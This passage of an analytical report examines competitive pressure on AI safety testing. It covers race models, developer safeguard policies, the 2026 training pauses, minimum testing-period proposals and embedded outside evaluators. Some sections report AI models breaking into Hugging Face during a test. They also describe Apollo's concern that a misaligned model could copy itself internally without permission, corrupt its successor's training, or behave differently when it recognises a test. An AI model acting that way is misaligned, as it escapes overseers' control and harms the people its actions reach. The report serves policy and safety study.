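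Hill and Stein also ran a randomized experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine that a rival was probably working on the same project planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told to imagine that no rival was working on it. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on that measure. When they extended the survey to other fields, competition shortened the planned time in every one.

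The answers concern imaginary projects, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists who received the wider survey completed it. But harder proteins can't explain the answers, because the imagined projects differed only in the competition. The experiment also suggests that scientists overreact to competition, or at least react to more of it than the archive can record. Even for a project of modest importance, structural biologists put the chance of a rival at 57%. The archive shows a race only if the losing team had already submitted its structure when the winner's came out, so it misses rivals who were further behind.

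Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. A software company can usually fix a rushed product for much less than rewriting it would cost, so the same amount of rushing may do less lasting damage in software.

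### When rivals improve quality

Some evidence from software suggests the opposite. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) measured how long vendors took to patch security flaws that several of them shared. Vendors patched faster when their rivals had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets had it, even though those companies couldn't take their customers. A likely reason is that one company's patch alerts attackers to the flaw, which makes anyone who hasn't fixed it yet an easier target.

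*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied web browsers, which are free to users and funded by advertising. Browser makers patched flaws faster when a few companies held most of the market than when it was split among more rivals, although the effect was weaker if the company itself was too dominant.

Neither study measured testing before release. A vendor that releases a product early and patches it quickly would do well on this measure. A rushed patch may itself be poorly tested.

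Competition can raise the costs of both delay and failure, and its effect on testing depends on which rises more. In the delay-cost formula, if a rival doubles both the cost of each day's delay and the extra cost of a late fix, the best day to stop testing doesn't change.

Competition makes failures more damaging to a company when buyers notice faults and can easily leave. Someone whose browser keeps crashing can install another in a few minutes. An employer that has spent months moving its records into a payroll program will tolerate many faults before switching, and the workers whom the program underpays can't switch at all. Payroll companies therefore gain more from signing customers before their rivals do.

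Both situations can arise with the same AI model. A user who gets a wrong answer can notice the mistake and try another company's chatbot. But that user can't tell whether the model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers, and may not leave even after learning that it would. An AI developer under pressure from rivals could therefore test more for mistakes that annoy customers and less for dangers to everyone else.

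### A race that can end in disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins and a failure is a disaster for all the teams.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c - s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 - e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

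Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all the teams choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains xse/μ. But it also adds x to the risk of a disaster if it wins, which costs x/n. No team wants to change when these are equal, which gives

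s = μ/(en)

or full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
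|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The surprising result is that knowing more about their own or their rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Some of these measures conflict with keeping capabilities secret, since teams that know nothing about each other will struggle to reach an agreement.

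The percentages are not forecasts. They depend on μ, which nobody knows how to measure for real AI companies. If μ were 2 instead of 1, two completely hostile teams with no information would take every precaution. The teams also choose their safety level once, for a single race, while real developers release one model after another and can learn from a rival's accident.

In the model, safety only slows a team down. A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI needs some safety to be effective in the real world. Nobody wants a coding agent that deletes files, so part of the work on safety also makes the product better. This is a good objection for faults that show up in ordinary use, but a dangerous ability can leave a product just as useful to its customers. The same participant suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator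 that set a minimum level of safety would remove the advantage of going below it, provided it could detect teams that did.

### What AI developers' policies say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards for a High or Critical ability if another developer releases a model with that ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the other model would already have raised the risk, so strict safeguards on its own model would prevent less harm. It must first confirm that the other developer has released such a model. It must also announce the change, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The rule is about safeguards, but a developer that can meet a lower standard for safeguards also needs less testing to show that it meets the standard.

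Two companies with this clause couldn't lower each other's standards step by step, because each would have to keep its standard above the other's. But one reckless company could still lead all the others to lower theirs. If its model refused 40% of dangerous requests, a competitor that had required 95% could in principle require only 50%. The competitor would first have to judge the added risk to be small, but it would also benefit from reaching that conclusion.

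In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still believes that stopping would be a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic can do more good by leading a "Race to the Top". To encourage this race, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

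This mechanism is the same as the one involving dissatisfied browser users, but with employees in place of customers, and it has the same weakness. A job candidate can see whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it spent three days or three weeks on the tests behind them. The essay also doesn't list the practices that spread this way, and its author has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

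In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic, by staying near the front, encourages other companies to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety. Mowshowitz believes that even the best current practices are inadequate, and if so, getting everyone to copy them doesn't justify a faster race. Mowshowitz also suspects that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they turned down.

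The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagrees with Amodei more directly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains the group's view that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. Development would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. The two sides disagree about how rivals would respond. A pause would accomplish far more if it persuaded a less careful rival to pause too than if it let that rival take the lead.

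### The delays of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two of the leading AI companies slowed down anyway.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers in any job where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let jobs resume one by one as it checked them. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring to more of the training. The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". When it moved Astra's paused jobs to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

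The two-week pause in AI training was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's framework required a pause at the Critical threshold, so the company was partly following a rule it had written before it knew what it would lose by pausing. This supports making such rules early, though one case can't show that OpenAI would have continued without the rule.

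The delay did little for outside evaluators. Apollo still had only three days with Astra before its release.

Anthropic also slowed down. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

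Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a competitor in six weeks while its researchers keep working on better methods. The model that starts training in January may therefore be more capable than the one that would have started in November.

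The forecasters expected more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that the wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave up much by postponing. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another group of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose this, because the chief executive had described the delay so publicly. A third thought that OpenAI's own safety problems had already slowed it by about as much that autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling behind. If so, Anthropic lost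 less than six weeks of its lead, and it slowed down when it faced less pressure from rivals.

### Does AI competition reduce testing?

Many people in the AI industry say competition affects their companies' decisions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. Amodei warned in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

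The signatories are in a good position to know about competitive pressure, but their statement doesn't estimate how much testing that pressure has prevented. Companies also have reasons to emphasize competition. A developer that blames competition for its speed takes less of the blame, and one that wants regulation has to argue that it can't slow down alone.

A correlation between competition and less testing would be better evidence, but there is little evidence of one in the AI industry. The published figures on how long testers had access to models before release don't establish a general decline in testing.

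Nobody has published causal evidence on whether competition makes AI developers test less. Hill and Stein could compare ordinary laboratories with groups that had little reason to race, and could randomly assign different instructions to scientists, but there is no comparable study of AI developers. The delays of 2026 show that a company with rivals can slow down, but not how long it would test without them. Their protein study makes an effect plausible, because AI developers largely agree on which abilities are valuable, and a company that comes second can lose customers and investors. But a scientist gets credit for a discovery only once, whereas an AI developer that loses one launch can try again within months.

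Researchers could get better evidence fairly cheaply. They could ask people who approve releases how long they would test a particular model, after telling a random half of them that a rival plans to release a similar one in two weeks. To study real decisions, they could check whether the same developer tests for less time when it launches just before a rival than when no rival launch is near. This would require developers to share the dates of each round of testing.

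## Should there be a minimum testing period?

Requiring every AI developer to wait a set number of days before using a new model could reduce the pressure to rush. Whoever writes the rule has to choose how long the wait lasts, when it starts, and what developers may not do during it.

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint on April 1 that closely resembles the final model, and finishes training on May 1. If a 30-day minimum testing period starts with the April checkpoint, it ends on May 1 and adds no delay. If it starts when training finishes, it lasts until May 31.

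A wait that applies only to public release may also have little effect. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, so a 30-day wait would not have delayed the release. The same wait before internal deployment would have kept most staff from using the model for the first month. A stricter rule could also stop the developer from training the model's successor during the wait.

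annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers send an auditor each checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. They would then have to wait a minimum number of calendar days before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. If the developer changed the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match, so it couldn't test one version and use another.

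Under this proposal, developers could keep training during the wait. If they had to pause training each time they submitted a checkpoint, they would have a reason to submit fewer. Their methods would also keep improving during the pause, which could lead to a sudden jump in the model's abilities when training resumed.

### From 10 days to 90

| Rule | Length | When the clock starts | What has to wait | Status |
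|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 20 business days for most evaluations | When evaluators begin work | Nothing directly | Voluntary guideline |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | End of training | Use in research on more capable models | Voluntary experiment |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days at first | End of training | Use in improving future models | Proposed law |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | When the auditor receives the hash | All internal use except safety testing | Proposed law |

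The European figure of about four weeks is a guide to how long an evaluation should take, and doesn't require a developer to hold back a finished model. The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but it doesn't set a number of days. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary code or in another way. A developer that signed the code and gave evaluators ten days would be departing from a guideline, but not automatically breaking the law. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

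US state laws mainly require disclosure, incident reporting and audits, not a minimum testing period. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties would prevent a developer from releasing a model after three days of testing if its published framework allowed that.

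Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower than annawang's proposal. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it applies to models that advance the frontier and bars only research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait is much shorter than what Amodei recommends for everyone, and links the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

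Amodei's proposed law, which Lifland quotes, would let a government agency increase the initial 60 to 90 days substantially. The law would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton suggests allowing developers to use only publicly released models for their own research, without setting a minimum number of days for testing. Outsiders would then see the same models the company's researchers were using. But a developer could speed up its research by releasing a model sooner, so the rule might shorten testing of the public version.

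### A speed limit or time to test?

Amodei intends the wait mainly to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. The wait doesn't itself require anyone to test the model, though he proposes separate legal requirements for testing and auditing.

A minimum testing period may do little to slow AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the old model let them work 80% as fast as the new one would, a 60-day wait would set them back only 12 days. These setbacks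 add up over successive models, and each one also delays the next model.

Lifland reports similar results for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Those estimates generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two, but by these estimates the wait alone would add much less.

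These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds up, and they don't measure what testers could learn during the wait. Even if a sixty-day wait slowed progress very little, it would be longer than nearly any outside evaluator is known to have had with a new model before release.

### What a minimum would change

A minimum period makes a developer wait, but it also makes testing during the wait cheaper. In the earlier example of a program with 200 faults, a day of testing cost $9,000 and the company did best to stop after 46 days. Suppose $6,000 of that daily cost was sales lost because of the delay. If a rule forbids release before day 60, the company loses those sales whether it tests or not, so another day of testing costs only $3,000. Testing would still save about $4,500 a day on day 60, so the company would do best to test until the wait ended, leaving ten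 faults instead of 20.

An AI developer's biggest loss from delaying a release may be its lead over a rival. If both companies have to wait 60 days before release, neither can get ahead by testing for only ten, and the company that finishes training first keeps its lead.

Evaluators could also plan around a testing period they know in advance and build tests for abilities that older tests don't cover. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to appear, for example when many copies work together, when a task lasts for weeks, or when a model remembers earlier work. More computing power can't always shorten such tests, because running a thousand copies of an agent for ten days would not show how one behaves on its 20th day. This is a good reason to lengthen the minimum as models improve, but it is also a weakness of starting at ten days.

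### Objections

A developer could comply with a minimum period while doing almost no testing, because the rule counts days, not effort. The minimum could also become the normal length, so that a company that would have tested for eight weeks stops after four. A rule could also set a minimum amount of work, such as the number of attempts at each dangerous task, but developers might then choose easy tasks. Charnock and colleagues instead suggest matching evaluators' access to the size of the change. A minor update might need only ordinary queries and basic information, while a large jump in ability might justify access to the model's internals and the right to fine-tune it. Someone would still have to judge whether the testers had used that access well.

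Competitors in other countries might not wait. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But Parekh reports that Amodei also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A delay of 126 days would use up about two-thirds of a six-month lead, or a third of a 12-month one, if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. The US could therefore keep its lead more easily through one or two such delays than through a long series of them. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

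A wait can also delay repairs. If a developer retrained a model to resist a new kind of attack, the vulnerable version might stay in service while the repaired one waited. annawang would let the auditor approve early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific emergency, and the body that set the rule would then confirm or cancel the approval. Amodei's narrower wait largely avoids the problem because it restricts research, not customers' use of a repaired model. Developers could also change a system prompt or a filter without changing the weights, and a rule based on the weights' hash wouldn't delay those changes.

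The hardest objection to answer is that companies could time their checkpoints to get around the minimum period. If the clock started with the first version of a model, a developer could submit an unfinished one 60 days before it expected to complete training. Giving every checkpoint its own clock would prevent this, but sending a hash takes almost no effort, so the developer could submit a checkpoint every day. Testers couldn't examine 60 versions thoroughly, and the developer might end up using one that testers had barely looked at. To prevent that, the auditor would need to check how much testing each checkpoint had received, as well as how long ago its hash arrived.

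A developer could also claim that a new model was too similar to an old one for the rule to apply. annawang would compare each model with the last one that completed the waiting period, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger the rule. Developers that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, but the proposal leaves its size open. Models below an absolute level of ability would be exempt, so that the rule didn't delay harmless products.

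### Why wait until the final checkpoint?

All four rules in the table allow safety testing before the wait ends, but testing itself can cause harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so none of these rules would have prevented the attack.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this incident to argue that tests on the final checkpoint come too late. A misaligned model could run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor, long before a public release. The danger also depends on how the company uses the model. Evaluators who receive only a finished model can't check whether monitoring covers every internal use or how staff respond to its alerts. The finished model may also recognize the test and behave differently.

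These are strong reasons to begin earlier, but the final tests are still necessary. A late round of training can change a model's behaviour, and the protections for public users may not be ready until just before release.

In continuous assessment, evaluators test a model repeatedly during its development and use. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best results on general benchmarks, whether in training or after release. It also suggests retesting after a significant update, such as a new tool or the ability to handle longer documents. Another company's progress can also be a reason to retest, because a technique it publishes may let users get more out of an existing model.

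A testing schedule tied to changes in risk is more responsive than a fixed number of days, but someone has to notice each change and decide whether it is large enough to require more testing. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and these events are easier to identify.

Evaluators need training records to do this work, but developers don't want to publish them. Apollo Research suggests that an outside reviewer examine the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. Developers know more about their own training runs, but an outside group can specialize in detecting models that secretly work against their developers and apply what it learns at several companies. This would require outside reviews to become normal practice across the industry.

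### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information might help attackers or competitors. It also wanted evaluators to be independent, which included holding no equity in the company they were evaluating. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

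On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo and METR have the roles closest to METR's role at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | – |
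| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from one training run |
| Scope | Risks from the company's models and its safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
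| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI can request redactions | – |

OpenAI gives each evaluator access based on the question it is studying. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning. METR can set its own priorities within its training run and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them.

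A narrow scope lets a small team investigate a question in depth, but the team may miss problems elsewhere in the company. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they don't fulfil a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. As described, METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to that level. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

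Both companies also limit the right to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can redact the evidence for them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

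Readers therefore know the argument is incomplete, which is better than not knowing, but they still can't check it. This matters especially here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets the company request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo could still find it hard to publish an employee's warning if the conversation was its only evidence.

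Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A minimum period could help with the last problem. An evaluator who found something alarming on day ten of a 60-day wait would have 50 days to investigate it and persuade the company to act. Evaluators inside the company could also make the wait harder to evade by checking that staff weren't using the model early and that someone was testing it.
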